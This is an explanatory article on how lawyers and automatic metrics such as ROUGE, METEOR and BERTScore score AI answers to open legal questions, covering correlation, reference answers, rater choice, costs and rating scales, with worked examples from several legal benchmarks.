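# How lawyers rate AI answers to legal questions, and how ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore compare

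## Legal questions with open answers and the two ways of scoring them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text in reply to text. People ask these models legal questions, such as what a clause in a contract requires, whether a detective may take a parent's phone, or how a court would decide a set of facts. The models answer in prose, so comparing one model with another requires scoring their answers. The two established methods are to have lawyers read and rate the answers, and to have a program score how closely each answer resembles one that a lawyer wrote.

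Multiple-choice questions need neither lawyers' ratings nor metrics such as ROUGE, because they come with an answer key. One question in the test from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) asks what follows when a contract contradicts a mandatory rule of the Commercial Code. The four options are relative nullity, absolute nullity and two versions of non-existence, and the correct answer under Article 889 of the Code is absolute nullity. A computer can mark such questions, and a model that guesses gets about a quarter of them right. Current models do well at this kind of work. On 1 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first on Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard, with 88.56% of legal reasoning tasks correct.

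A free-text answer is one that the model writes itself instead of choosing from given options. *LexRubric* (2026), a set of Chinese legal questions, uses a slightly narrower definition, which also excludes answers that must follow a fixed structure. Four kinds of task recur in the research.

The messiest questions come from the public. For *Elevating Legal LLM Responses*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 16,190 criminal law questions and lawyers' replies from Justia, an American legal website. The questions average 67 words and the replies 40. One user wanted to drop charges they had pressed against a boyfriend. The lawyer replied that the decision was up to the district attorney once the state had filed charges.

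A question about a contract can be answered from the contract itself. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model asked "What are the payment terms?" about a service agreement. The model answered that payment follows the schedule in the statement of services, and that invoices are due within 45 days of receipt unless otherwise stated in the order form. In the marked-up version of this answer, two statements are correct and the one about the order form is irrelevant. The answer also omits the supplier's right to suspend its services if the customer pays late.

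In an exam case, the student gets a page of facts and writes a full solution. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) collects 596 such cases from German law. A German solution has four steps: name the rule, define its elements, match the facts to each element, and state the result. Graders mark all four steps, so a solution with the correct result still loses points if it doesn't match the facts to the elements. By *LexRubric*'s definition, such a solution is a borderline case of free text, though nobody could mark it with an answer key.

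The last type is short questions of doctrine, and the German collection has 531 of them. In a Colombian example from Manrique and colleagues, the question is whether an article of the Commercial Code, which gives commercial agents a payment when their contract ends, conflicts with the Civil Code, which lets people waive rights that concern only themselves. The expert answers that the two do not conflict, following a 2011 Supreme Court judgment that allows the parties to waive the payment if they act in good faith.

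### Why there is no answer key

Some legal questions have one right answer, such as whether a statute exists, but many do not. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, hold that two opposing answers can both be of high quality if each meets the standards of the discipline. They worked with sixteen American contracts professors on 40 questions of the kind that first-year students bring to office hours. The professors' ratings suggest a shared standard, though nobody can write it down in advance as a list of permitted sentences. When two or more professors judged the same pair of answers, one by a model and one by a colleague, their agreement averaged about 0.77 on policy questions and 0.65 on hypothetical cases, more than a shared liking for the model's answers alone would produce.

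Even a settled answer holds only for a place and a time. The answer about the agent's payment applies in Colombia for as long as the courts follow the 2011 judgment. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attaches a date to any question whose answer may change and instructs the model to answer as of that date. In 66 of its 413 questions on American law, the answer depends on whether a rule is still good law.

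A single sentence can make a mostly sensible answer harmful. Yao and colleagues put the question about the boyfriend to LLaMA-2-13B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. Most of the reply was sound, including its advice to contact the prosecutor's office and consult a lawyer. But it opened by saying that the user had the right to drop the charges at any time, and a frightened reader may well act on that. The next sentence said that the state might proceed anyway, but this hardly corrects the first.

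Newer models still often give answers that are mostly right but not fully right. Drozdov and colleagues tested thirteen models released between February and June 2026 and used a language model to grade the answers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4% of the available marks but met every requirement, with valid citations, on only 42.9% of the questions.

### Ratings by lawyers and comparison with a reference answer

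In the first method, lawyers score each answer, often from 1 to 5, for qualities such as accuracy, specificity and practical usefulness, or they pick the better of two answers. The method's strength is that a competent lawyer can check an answer against the law or the document, and so catch a false statement in fluent prose or a missing exception. Enguehard and colleagues asked four lawyers how they review a colleague's work. One compares each sentence with the matching part of the contract, and another searches the contract for key words to find what the answer left out.

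Having experts rate answers takes a lot of time. Salinas and colleagues obtained 2,918 comparisons from their professors in August 2025 but could cover only two systems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and its NotebookLM, which had access to the casebook. (A system here means a model together with its prompt and any search tool, rated as one unit.) They used a language model as judge to rank newer models. Manrique and colleagues had 737 free-text questions and fifteen models, for a total of 11,055 answers. At five minutes per answer, a lawyer would need about 920 hours to read them all once.

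Lawyers also agree with one another less than one might hope. Nagl and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Clemens Hufeld, who had 23 graders mark the same 15 beginners' law exams on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for the same exam differed by 6.47 points on average. One lawyer's score is therefore a rough measurement, and a study needs several raters, which multiplies the cost.

In the second method, a program compares the model's answer with a reference answer written by an expert, and an overlap metric expresses their similarity as a number. ROUGE and METEOR are based on shared words. BERTScore compares word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words in their context, so it gives some credit for a paraphrase. Scoring ten thousand answers this way requires little more than a computer, and most of the work goes into preparing the reference answers. Drozdov and colleagues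 needed about four attorney-hours to build each item, including the question, answer, sources, marking scheme and review, or roughly 1,650 hours for the whole set. They only have to do this once, whereas rating answers takes lawyers the same amount of time for each new model.

Overlap metrics measure how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, so they capture legal correctness only to the extent that correct answers resemble the reference. Suppose the reference answer is "You cannot drop the charges yourself." The answer "You can drop the charges yourself" is wrong but shares five of its six words with the reference. "That decision now belongs to the district attorney" is right but shares only "the". The effect is weaker in real answers, which are longer, but it remains. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions on statutes, reports that ROUGE and BERTScore generally rose when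 models received the relevant legal text, but did not always follow factual correctness. In the Colombian test, the BERTScores of all fifteen models fell between 0.699 and 0.717, although their correctness scores from language-model graders differed clearly, ranging from 0.309 to 0.451.

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE in 2004 for evaluating summaries, and Satanjeev Banerjee and Alon Lavie published METEOR in 2005 for evaluating machine translation. Researchers later applied both to legal answers. A summary or a translation has a source text that largely fixes its content, so similarity to a good example is a plausible sign of quality. The writer of a legal answer has more freedom to choose which rule to start from, which facts to stress and how much to warn the reader. Researchers usually test whether the metrics work for legal answers by measuring how well they correlate with human scores.

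### Correlation, by answer and by system

A correlation coefficient is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how far two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 1 they agree perfectly, at 0 there is no consistent relation of the kind the coefficient measures, and at −1 one falls as the other rises. Two coefficients dominate this literature. Pearson's takes the size of the differences into account. For ratings x and metric scores y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, it is

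r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Spearman's coefficient, written ρ, replaces each score with its rank and applies Pearson's formula to the ranks. Suppose lawyers rate four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a metric scores them 10, 11, 12 and 40. The order is the same, so ρ is 1. Pearson's r is 0.81, because the lawyers' ratings are evenly spaced while the metric's last score is far above the other three. *Discourse Structure in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2017) uses Spearman's coefficient to compare rankings of translation systems, and in some cases Pearson's as well.

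When nearly all the legal answers being scored are correct, Pearson's coefficient depends mostly on the few that aren't. Enguehard and colleagues had this problem because more than 90% of their answers were fully correct. Changing one score could shift the coefficient substantially, so they also reported a second measure.

What one correlates matters at least as much as which coefficient one uses. Suppose several systems answer the same n questions. The answer-level correlation is the average of n correlations, one for each question, between the lawyers' ratings of the systems' answers and the metric's scores. The system-level correlation is the correlation between the systems' average ratings and their average metric scores, each taken over all the questions. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) defines both this way. Other studies compute the answer-level correlation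 over all the answers pooled together.

Results at the two levels can contradict each other. In this made-up example, three systems answer four questions. Each cell shows a lawyer's rating from 1 to 5, then an overlap score from 0 to 100.

| System | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 / 18 | 3 / 26 | 4 / 22 | 4 / 22 | 4 / 22 |
| B | 2 / 24 | 4 / 16 | 4 / 16 | 2 / 24 | 3 / 20 |
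| C | 2 / 18 | 2 / 18 | 1 / 22 | 3 / 14 | 2 / 18 |

The lawyer's and the metric's average scores both rank A first, B second and C third, at equal distances, so the system-level correlation is 1. Within individual questions, however, they tend to disagree. On question 1 the metric scores B's poor answer above A's excellent one, and on question 3 it gives C's worst answer the same score as A's good one. Pearson's r for the four questions is −0.50, −0.19, −0.50 and −0.19, so the answer-level correlation, their mean, is −0.34. Pooling all twelve answers gives nearly the same result, −0.32. A firm could have relied on this metric to choose among the three systems, but not to stop bad answers before they reached a client, because it would have stopped the wrong ones.

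Averaging has this effect because a metric's errors on single answers partly cancel over many questions, while a steady difference between systems remains. Real data show the same tendency, though less strongly. Nagl and colleagues compared BERTScore with a language-model judge's marks on twelve systems' solutions to 15 exam cases, written in May 2026. The Pearson correlation by answer was 0.48 and the Spearman correlation by system was 0.83. Because these are different measures, the gap between the two figures is only approximate. In machine translation, *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) cites correlations above 0.9 by system and below 0.5 by sentence for BLEU, an older relative of ROUGE. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review, describes the same pattern across several studies.

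A high system-level correlation still deserves some suspicion, because it is calculated from only one data point per system. With three systems, a metric that ranked them at random would match the lawyers' order one time in six. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) found that most of its system-level correlations were statistically insignificant, whereas its sentence-level correlations, which had far more data points, were all significant but rather low. The correlation also depends on how different the systems are. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) looked only at pairs of summarisation systems with similar automatic scores, which are common among rival systems. For those pairs, their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgment was near 0.

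## Choosing the questions, the reference answers and the lawyers

### Where the questions come from

Questions from a public forum are ones people really ask, but the people who post them often leave out facts that a lawyer would need and may not know what their legal problem is. In one of the Justia questions that Yao and colleagues collected, someone asks whether a friend can take a young woman to court to clear his name, because she accuses him of having touched her when she was six. The lawyer who answered did not address suing her, and advised the friend to keep silent and to get a lawyer before speaking to the police. Any system meant for the public has to handle questions like this, where the writer overlooks the legal danger. However, nobody can ask the writer for the missing facts, and the mix of topics depends on who happened to post.

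Experts who write questions can decide what to cover. Salinas and colleagues had each professor submit eight questions, two from each of four categories: a case or statute, a doctrine, a hypothetical case, and the policy behind a rule. The team then picked ten per category. The professors could also label a question, for instance as having a clear answer, depending on a vague standard, or resting on a false premise that the answer should correct. Organisers can use such labels to check whether a result holds for open questions as well as settled ones. In this study, the models' lead over the professors did not differ significantly between labels. The Colombian benchmark of Manrique and colleagues covers ten areas of law and has short-answer questions at three levels of difficulty, from naming the competent authority to resolving a conflict between norms. But experts write tidy questions in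 legal vocabulary, and a system that answers those well may still do badly when a worried parent asks a question in one long run-on sentence.

Exam cases come with a known level of difficulty, a marking tradition and often a model solution. They also state all the facts, whereas a practising lawyer has to find them out. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and programs grade open legal answers, focuses mainly on exams and does not claim that its findings apply to memos, contract drafting or legal research.

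Some questions turn out to be unanswerable, whatever their source. Experts had reviewed the multiple-choice questions in the Colombian test, but among those that nearly every model got wrong, two concerned a resolution whose text was missing from the prompt, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". In *LEXam* (2025), a collection of Swiss law exams, the raters had to replace one of 50 questions because it might not make sense on its own. A simple precaution is to have a lawyer who did not write the questions try to answer them from the prompt alone.

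### Questions that models may have seen

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, so a model may have read a published exam with its solution and may answer partly from memory. Nagl and colleagues took 581 of their German cases from a freely available journal for law students. They also wrote 15 new cases and kept them unpublished until the models had answered. The models ranked in much the same order on both sets, but exposure that helped every model about equally would not have changed the order. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 69.3 points out of 100 on the new cases and 58.7 on the published ones, but the published set includes state examinations, which are harder, so its lower score there doesn't rule out help from memory.

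Writing new questions is the safest way to avoid testing a model on questions it was trained on. For *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three Thai bar examiners write three questions and their reference answers before anyone sat the mock exam, so no model could have been trained on them. The team has since released the questions, so later models may have been. Keeping questions private protects them for longer, but readers then have to take their quality on trust, as with the 224 proprietary American questions in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, by Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025).

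### Rating only a sample

Yu and colleagues drew 20 of their 224 questions at random for detailed rating. A random draw is fair on average, but the full set covers federal law and at least eight states, so a draw of 20 could easily miss a state with few questions.

Stratified sampling avoids this. The organisers divide the questions into groups, such as by area or difficulty, and draw a fixed number from each. The Korean study *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) gave its lawyers 15 easy, 15 medium and 14 hard problems. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose 30 of 100 tasks from commercial legal practice to balance complexity, practice area and task type. Of these, 16 were on transactions and 14 on litigation.

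A stratified sample can distort the overall average if its groups are not in their original proportions. Manrique and colleagues had 737 free-text questions, 55 of which called for a long analysis. They chose 350 for closer study, including all 55, so a plain average over the sample would give those 55 about twice the weight they have in the full set. Averaging within each group first, then weighting each group's average by its share of the full set, corrects this.

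The sample also has to suit the study's purpose. Nagl and colleagues had people grade 45 solutions, three for each of the 15 new cases. One was by an unaided person, one by a person using AI, and one by a model, and the models were rotated from case to case. This sample suited their aim, which was to test whether an automatic grader agrees with people. They could not have used it to rank the twelve models, because most would have had only one or two solutions, each to a different case. To compare systems, the lawyers should see every system's answer to the same questions.

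### How reference answers go wrong

Forum replies such as those from Justia can be too short. One parent asked whether a detective had the right to take their phone out of the room during their son's interview. The lawyer replied in one sentence that the phone must come back undamaged and that the parent could always end the interview. This is useful advice, but it doesn't answer the question. If a model answered it by correctly explaining when the police may seize a phone, its answer would be quite unlike the reference.

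Other replies are written for one jurisdiction. In the reply about the charges against a boyfriend, the lawyer wrote that "the Commonwealth" had filed them. Only four American states call themselves commonwealths. An answer that says "the State" matches one fewer word of the reference, even though the legal meaning is the same. Where the states' laws differ, a correct answer for Texas may contradict a reference written for Pennsylvania. The prompt should therefore name the jurisdiction. It should also give a date, because published solutions go out of date. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) told the models to apply the law in force on the day of the exam.

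An answer written by an expert can still be poor. The professors in the study by Salinas and colleagues aimed to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and did no research, as in office hours. Their colleagues later flagged an average of 12.06% of these answers as likely to mislead a student or hinder learning, with rates for individual professors ranging from 1% to almost 40%. The study compared these answers with the models' answers and never used them as references, but a forum reply written as quickly is hardly safer to use as one. A second lawyer should therefore review every reference answer. For *PLawBench* (2026), a set of Chinese practice questions, 39 legal experts wrote the questions and answers and 17 senior ones led the review, at an average of three hours per item.

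Having a model write the first draft is much faster. For the Korean set *KoBLEX* (2025), GPT-4o generated questions and answers, and each legal expert then revised 20 items and evaluated 60 in an estimated two and a half hours, or about two minutes per item. That is enough time to catch an obvious mistake, but it leaves most of GPT-4o's wording in place, which may favour models that write like GPT-4o when a program later counts shared words.

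The model solutions in German exam collections have few of the faults of forum replies. They set out every step of the analysis, so an answer that gets only half the steps right can earn credit for that half. But they take one side on every disputed point. For example, the reference may conclude that the parties made a contract and then discuss damages for its breach. A student who argues plausibly that there was no contract will discuss unjust enrichment instead, and the rest of the two texts will have little in common.

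As Nagl explains, German examination law forbids examiners to mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, though they may give it fewer points than a stronger one. They also may not penalise an error again in the steps that follow from it. A program that measures similarity to a single reference breaks both rules, because it deducts points at every step after the answer departs from the reference. A human rater who is told to treat the reference as an answer key can do the same.

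One partial remedy is to mark the essential parts of a reference answer. The attorney editors who wrote the reference answers for Yu and colleagues separated required information from helpful information, such as supporting cases, so a model's completeness score doesn't fall if it cites a different supporting case. Yu and colleagues still acknowledge that legal questions often have valid citations that aren't in the reference. Any measure that accepts only the listed authorities will count those citations as errors.

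### Who should rate, and how many per answer

Practising lawyers are the natural judges of practical usefulness because they know what they would be willing to send to a client. Professors have experience grading and know the doctrinal disputes. Law graduates cost less and can take over narrower tasks, such as checking citations, which takes patience and access to a database more than long experience. In a study by Choi and colleagues, a law school graduate checked 3,016 references to statutes and precedents in all three models' answers to the Japanese bar exam and marked those that did not exist or misstated their source. Of the 441 precedents, 295 were false. Comparing a response with a reference answer is also easier than judging it unaided. In *LEXam*, three legally trained members of the team did this under a law professor's supervision.

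Raters should know the area of law they are judging, because a tax lawyer may well overlook a wrong deadline in family law. The professors who worked with Salinas and colleagues all taught contracts from the same casebook. But experts who agree to take part may differ from those who decline. The team invited sixty professors, and sixteen accepted. Of those sixteen, 38% taught at the fourteen most prestigious American law schools, compared with 22% of all sixty. Such a group may have stricter or otherwise different standards.

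The Japanese study, from April 2026, matched graders to questions most closely. Seven members of a university law faculty each graded one compulsory subject. They marked 189 answers to 21 questions from the exams of 2021 to 2023. GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the answers. All three were released in 2024 or 2025 and are far behind the models of late 2026. Each model answered with the question alone, with sample answers added, and with both sample answers and the relevant statutes. The average mark was 25.6 out of 100, barely above the threshold of 25, below which a real candidate fails outright. No answer was graded excellent, and 5.3% were graded good.

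The marks differed widely by subject. The table gives the average over all nine combinations of model and condition, and the share of legal references that the graduate found to be false.

| Subject | Average mark (0–100) | False references |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | 36.9 | 20.6% |
| Commercial law | 35.4 | 24.8% |
| Administrative law | 31.5 | 14.8% |
| Criminal procedure | 27.2 | 41.4% |
| Civil procedure | 20.8 | 21.2% |
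| Penal law | 17.9 | 16.0% |
| Civil law | 9.2 | 24.7% |

The marks don't establish that these models were four times as good at constitutional law as at civil law. Each subject had only one grader, so the same marks could result from harder civil law questions, models that knew less civil law, or a severe civil law professor. The false references offer a rough independent check, since one person counted them in every subject. The counts don't follow the marks. Civil law had about as many false references as commercial law, and criminal procedure had by far the most but ranked in the middle on marks. This is a reason to doubt that the marks reflect the models' knowledge alone, though an answer can fail without citing anything false.

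Comparisons between models within a subject are more reliable, because a grader who is equally strict with every model lowers all the marks together. But they can still be hard to interpret. When the models had only the question, the constitutional law grader gave o3 an average of 51.3 and Claude 3 Opus 20.7, while the penal law grader gave them 18.7 and 18.3. o3 may have been better at constitutional law, or that grader may have liked the way it wrote, and only a second grader in the same subject could have helped settle which.

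In the study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, three Thai examiners each marked all 50 answers to one question, and then all three marked the same 15 answers, five per question. They largely agreed on two of the questions. The other question concerned a director who acted beyond his authority. Three answers to it reached the correct result but did not cite the decisive provision, an exception that protects people who deal with the company in good faith. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. The official marking rules don't cover this case, so both ways of marking are defensible. The examiner originally assigned to this question was one of the lenient two. Without the second round, his or her marks would have been the only expert assessment, and if the strict examiner had been assigned instead, the same answers would have failed.

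This is a reason to use several raters per answer, as in *GreekBarBench* (2025), where two licensed lawyers both scored five models' answers to 87 questions. Yu and colleagues instead used one expert per answer to cover more answers for the same money. That is a reasonable choice when the aim is an average over many answers and the experts are known to have similar standards, but a study with one rater per answer can't test whether they do. The Thai arrangement is a good compromise because it needs only 30 marks beyond the first 150, whereas having all three examiners mark everything would take 300 more.

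The person who wrote the reference answer knows the intended solution and may be less open to a different one when rating answers. Nagl and colleagues also had the author of each case grade the solutions, but kept those grades separate from the three blind reviews when they measured agreement among the graders.

### How lawyers check an answer, and what it costs

Enguehard and colleagues interviewed four lawyers, who described different methods for evaluating an answer. None had been qualified for more than five years. The first compares the answer with the contract sentence by sentence. The second picks out the key elements the answer should contain, such as all five exceptions if the contract has five. The third checks whether the answer addresses the question, opens each citation, searches the contract for key words to find what is missing, and finally scrolls through the whole document.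 The fourth also opens every citation and looks for gaps, considers how clauses and definitions affect one another, and then checks clarity, formatting and figures.

The team drew a common procedure from these accounts, in which a lawyer splits the answer into separate statements, checks each against the source, asks whether the correct ones are relevant, and then looks for omissions. But the accounts differ. The first lawyer doesn't mention looking for omissions, while the second mentions little else. If every sentence in an answer were true but an exception was missing, the first lawyer might well pass it and the second would not. Organisers who want comparable ratings should therefore tell raters which checks to make. They should also remember that all four lawyers were describing work on contracts. A rater can search a contract for what an answer left out, but for a question about the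 law in general, they would have to search every statute and judgment that might apply.

This is why the work is slow. Yu and colleagues estimate that an expert needs around 45 minutes to evaluate one answer thoroughly, which includes checking the citations, verifying the reasoning and deciding whether the authorities apply. Consider a modest study with 100 questions, three systems and three lawyers who each rate everything:

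100 × 3 × 3 = 900 ratings

900 × 45 minutes = 675 hours

Each lawyer would work 225 hours, or more than five full-time weeks. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers from their partner firms at $1,000 an hour and that of experts recruited through a data company at $125 an hour. The study would cost $675,000 at the first rate and about $84,000 at the second. Reading each of the 11,055 free-text answers in the Colombian benchmark once, carefully, would take one lawyer about 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

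At ten minutes per rating, the modest study drops to 150 hours, or 50 per lawyer, and costs $150,000 or about $19,000, depending on the hourly rate. Ten minutes is enough to read the answer, compare it with the reference and notice an obvious error or a failure to address the question. The rater will rarely have time to open the citations. The Japanese exam answers contained 16 legal references each on average, so even a minute for each would exceed the limit. The rater also won't have time to look for omissions, except for points that the reference happens to mention.

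The faster pace harms accuracy ratings most, because a lawyer can't tell an invented precedent from a real one without looking it up. Specificity ratings suffer less, since a lawyer can judge specificity fairly well from the question and answer alone. If the budget allows only ten minutes, it may be better to have a law graduate check the citations beforehand and give the lawyers the results, or to have the lawyers carefully rate answers to fewer questions.

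## Defining accuracy, specificity and practical usefulness

Yao and colleagues asked three legal professionals to score answers from 1 to 5 on three criteria, each with a short definition. Accuracy is whether an answer is correct and free from factual errors. Specificity is whether it directly addresses the issues raised in the question with a clear, targeted reply instead of a general one. Practical usefulness, which the study calls adoptability, is whether an answer is "practically useful and can be directly provided to users".

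The definitions are sensible, but they describe only a good answer, which leaves a lawyer without enough guidance when choosing between a 2 and a 4.

### What the definitions leave open

Suppose a tenant who has lost in court asks what to do next. The answer "You can appeal" may be true but omit a ten-day time limit. It is still accurate under the definition because it contains no factual error, even though a tenant who relies on it could miss the deadline. Researchers treat omissions in different ways. Enguehard and colleagues count them against an answer's relevance but not its correctness. *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (Nguyen, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) scores completeness separately, as does *TUSI* (Karimi, Safayani and Basiri, 2026), a benchmark of questions from Iranian legal consultations.

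A study with only three criteria needs a rule for scoring omissions. One workable rule is that an omission lowers accuracy if it makes something in the answer false for the person asking, and otherwise lowers practical usefulness. If the answer tells the tenant that he can appeal, but an exception bars him, it is inaccurate. If it only leaves out the ten-day deadline, it is accurate but of little use. Other rules would also work, provided all the lawyers follow the same one. Without a rule, one lawyer will deduct a point for accuracy, another for usefulness and a third for both because of the same omission.

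Accuracy should mean agreement with the law that governs the question. Many systems first search a collection of statutes and then write an answer from what they find. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the search returns the wrong provision, the model may summarise it faithfully and still misstate the law. A lawyer who sees only the answer and the retrieved provision will be tempted to score how well the two match, which would miss this error.

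Specificity is hard to judge when an answer is true but general. When the Justia user asked how a friend could clear his name of an accusation of touching a child, LLaMA-2-13B replied that the right course depended on the circumstances and the jurisdiction, that the friend should consult a criminal lawyer, and that a defamation claim was one possibility. Little of this is wrong, but Yao and colleagues call the reply comparatively generic because it lacks the human lawyer's other piece of advice, which was to keep silent. That seems fair, since the question included all the information needed to give that advice.

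Other questions do lack facts needed to answer them. Nobody can tell a person how long they have to sue without knowing where they live and what happened. Sehwag (2026), in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*, says that applying the law to a person partly means noticing what is missing and knowing when to ask. The benchmark, SG-LegalClarify, tests this skill in 19 models, using 1,860 scenarios under Singapore law. A general answer to a question with missing facts deserves a high score if it names the missing fact and explains how that fact would change the advice. Asking questions is not enough, however. In Vals AI's *Immigration Bench*, which tested 25 models on 262 questions about American immigration law, the models that asked the user more questions earned credit for finding facts, but their legal guidance was no better.

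The third definition combines two requirements, and an answer can meet one without the other. A draft letter with one wrong date is practically useful to a lawyer, who can fix it in a minute, but the lawyer could not send it directly to a client. The definition also leaves open who the user is. The questions in the study came from the public, so the lawyers presumably imagined a member of the public reading the answer. It is better for organisers to name the user in the instructions.

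### A description for each score

Raters agree more easily on a number if it stands for something they can recognise. The top row of the table below restates Yao and colleagues' definitions with the gaps filled in. The other rows are suggestions, and their wording would differ in a study of contracts or exam answers.

| Score | Accuracy | Specificity | Practical usefulness to the named user |
|---|---|---|---|
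| 5 | Everything that matters is correct, and no exception that applies to the user is missing | Answers the question asked and uses the facts that bear on it, or names the missing fact that decides it | Could go to the user unchanged |
| 4 | The conclusion is right, but a minor statement is wrong, too strong or too weak | Answers the question but ignores a fact of some importance | Could go to the user after light editing |
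| 3 | The conclusion is broadly right, but a statement that affects the user's choices is wrong | Deals with the right issue in general terms and leaves the user to apply them | Needs an addition or correction of substance, such as a missing deadline |
| 2 | The conclusion is wrong or the answer contradicts it, though parts of the law are right | Describes the area of law and only touches on the question | Needs rewriting, though parts can stay |
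| 1 | The conclusion is wrong, and so is most of what supports it | Would fit almost any question in the area, or answers a different one | Contains nothing worth keeping |

The specificity criteria don't include truth, so an answer can be entirely wrong and still score 5 for specificity. The usefulness score measures how much work a lawyer would have to do before sending the answer.

### The woman who wanted to drop the charges

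One example from Yao and colleagues is good for trying out the scale because the answers differ on the point the user asked about. In it, a woman wanted to drop the charges against her boyfriend, who already had a felony conviction. The charges included aggravated assault and possession of a firearm.

The lawyer told her that the decision was no longer hers, that she was now an important witness in the district attorney's case, and that few district attorneys would drop charges this serious. The prosecutors had to let her have a say but did not have to follow her wishes, so she should be open with them and her advocate.

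LLaMA-2-13B's reply opened with her right to drop the charges at any time, then added that the State might still proceed, citing the severity of the charges and the boyfriend's record. It also advised her to be honest with the prosecutor's office about her reasons and to expect a request for a written statement.

The third answer came from the Logical-Semantic Integration Model (LSIM), the system the study proposes. LSIM looks up similar questions and lawyers' replies to them, then passes these to a language model, again LLaMA-2-13B. Its answer was that she might not have the authority to drop the charges, because the decision now lay with the prosecutor. It suggested that she speak to the prosecutor's office and consider a protective order. It also included the strange claim that prosecutors may be willing to dismiss the charges "especially considering your boyfriend's criminal history".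 A criminal record normally makes prosecutors less willing to dismiss. The next sentence of the answer added that his record may not influence the decision at all.

The following scores are illustrative. The lawyers in the study rated a different plain model, LLaMA-3-8B.

| Answer | Accuracy | Specificity | Practical usefulness to the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 2 | 5 | 2 |
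| LSIM | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The lawyer's answer loses a point for usefulness because it assumes that the asker already has an advocate and knows how to reach the prosecutors. One more line would fix this. LLaMA-2-13B's answer reaches the wrong conclusion and partly retracts it in the next sentence, which fits the description of a 2 for accuracy. But it gets a 5 for specificity because it answers her question and uses both the severity of the charges and the boyfriend's record. LSIM's answer gets a 4 for specificity because it never mentions how serious the charges are.

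LSIM's accuracy score is the most open to dispute. Its conclusion is right, but "may not have the authority" is too tentative, and the sentence about the boyfriend's record is wrong. A lawyer who thought this sentence might raise false hopes could justify a 3. Two lawyers who disagreed about the score could use the descriptions to explain where they differ.

### Scales, choices, rubrics and marked-up answers

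Scoring a whole answer from 1 to 5 is quick, and the scores are easy to average. But a 3 doesn't show what was wrong with the answer, and averaging treats all the steps between scores as equal. For example, Enguehard and colleagues converted their lawyers' scores of 1 to 5 into 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In the accuracy column above, the step from 3 to 2 separates a right conclusion from a wrong one, and most clients would care about it far more than about the step from 5 to 4.

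A lawyer can instead choose the better of two answers. This requires no descriptions and works well when the answers are close in quality. But the result doesn't show whether either answer was good enough to use, and each lawyer decides privately how to weigh a legal error against a missing next step. The contracts professors who worked with Salinas and colleagues chose between answers and could also flag either one as harmful, which partly solves the first problem.

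A rubric is a list of requirements that an expert writes in advance for each question. For the dropped charges, it might require the answer to state that the woman cannot drop them, that the district attorney decides, that she may tell the prosecutors what she wants, and that they need not follow her wishes. Omissions need no special rule because a missing item earns no credit. *LexRubric* uses rubrics to locate the specific source of a failure, which a single number can't do.

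An answer can meet most of a rubric's requirements and still fail the most important one. As of 28 October 2026, the best model in Immigration Bench, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met an average of 75.4% of the items per question but met every item on only 26.3% of the questions. Rubrics also miss anything their writers did not foresee. Nobody would have thought to add an item about the boyfriend's record helping him, so LSIM's strange sentence would not have lowered its score.

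The fourth format is to divide the answer into separate statements and mark each of them. LeMAJ, the method of Enguehard and colleagues, turns the procedure they drew from their interviews with lawyers into four tags. A factually wrong statement is "incorrect", a right one that doesn't help to answer the question is "irrelevant", and the rest are "correct". Important information that the answer left out goes on the list as "missing". A language model does this in the automatic version, and lawyers can do the same by hand. With C, I, R and M for the numbers of correct, incorrect, irrelevant and missing statements, the scores are:

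Correctness = C / (C + I)

Precision = C / (C + R)

Recall = C / (C + M)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the overall relevance score. The answer about payment terms described earlier had two correct statements, none incorrect, one irrelevant and one missing. Its correctness is therefore 2/2 = 1, and its precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3.

The statement tagged irrelevant was that the order form might set different payment terms. It is arguably relevant, because it qualifies the 45-day limit. Tagging it as relevant raises precision to 1, recall to 3/4 and F1 to 0.86. Enguehard and colleagues acknowledge that relevance can be subjective, and they adjust their prompts to make the language model more or less strict about it.

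Counting statements also gives every statement the same weight. Suppose a lawyer divides LLaMA-2-13B's answer about the charges into ten relevant statements and finds that only the first is false. Correctness is then 0.9, even though the answer misinformed the woman about the only thing she had asked. Precision is 1, because its calculation excludes incorrect statements. Enguehard and colleagues note that users of the method can give more weight to omissions where these matter most. For advice to the public, giving more weight to errors in the main conclusion seems at least as important.

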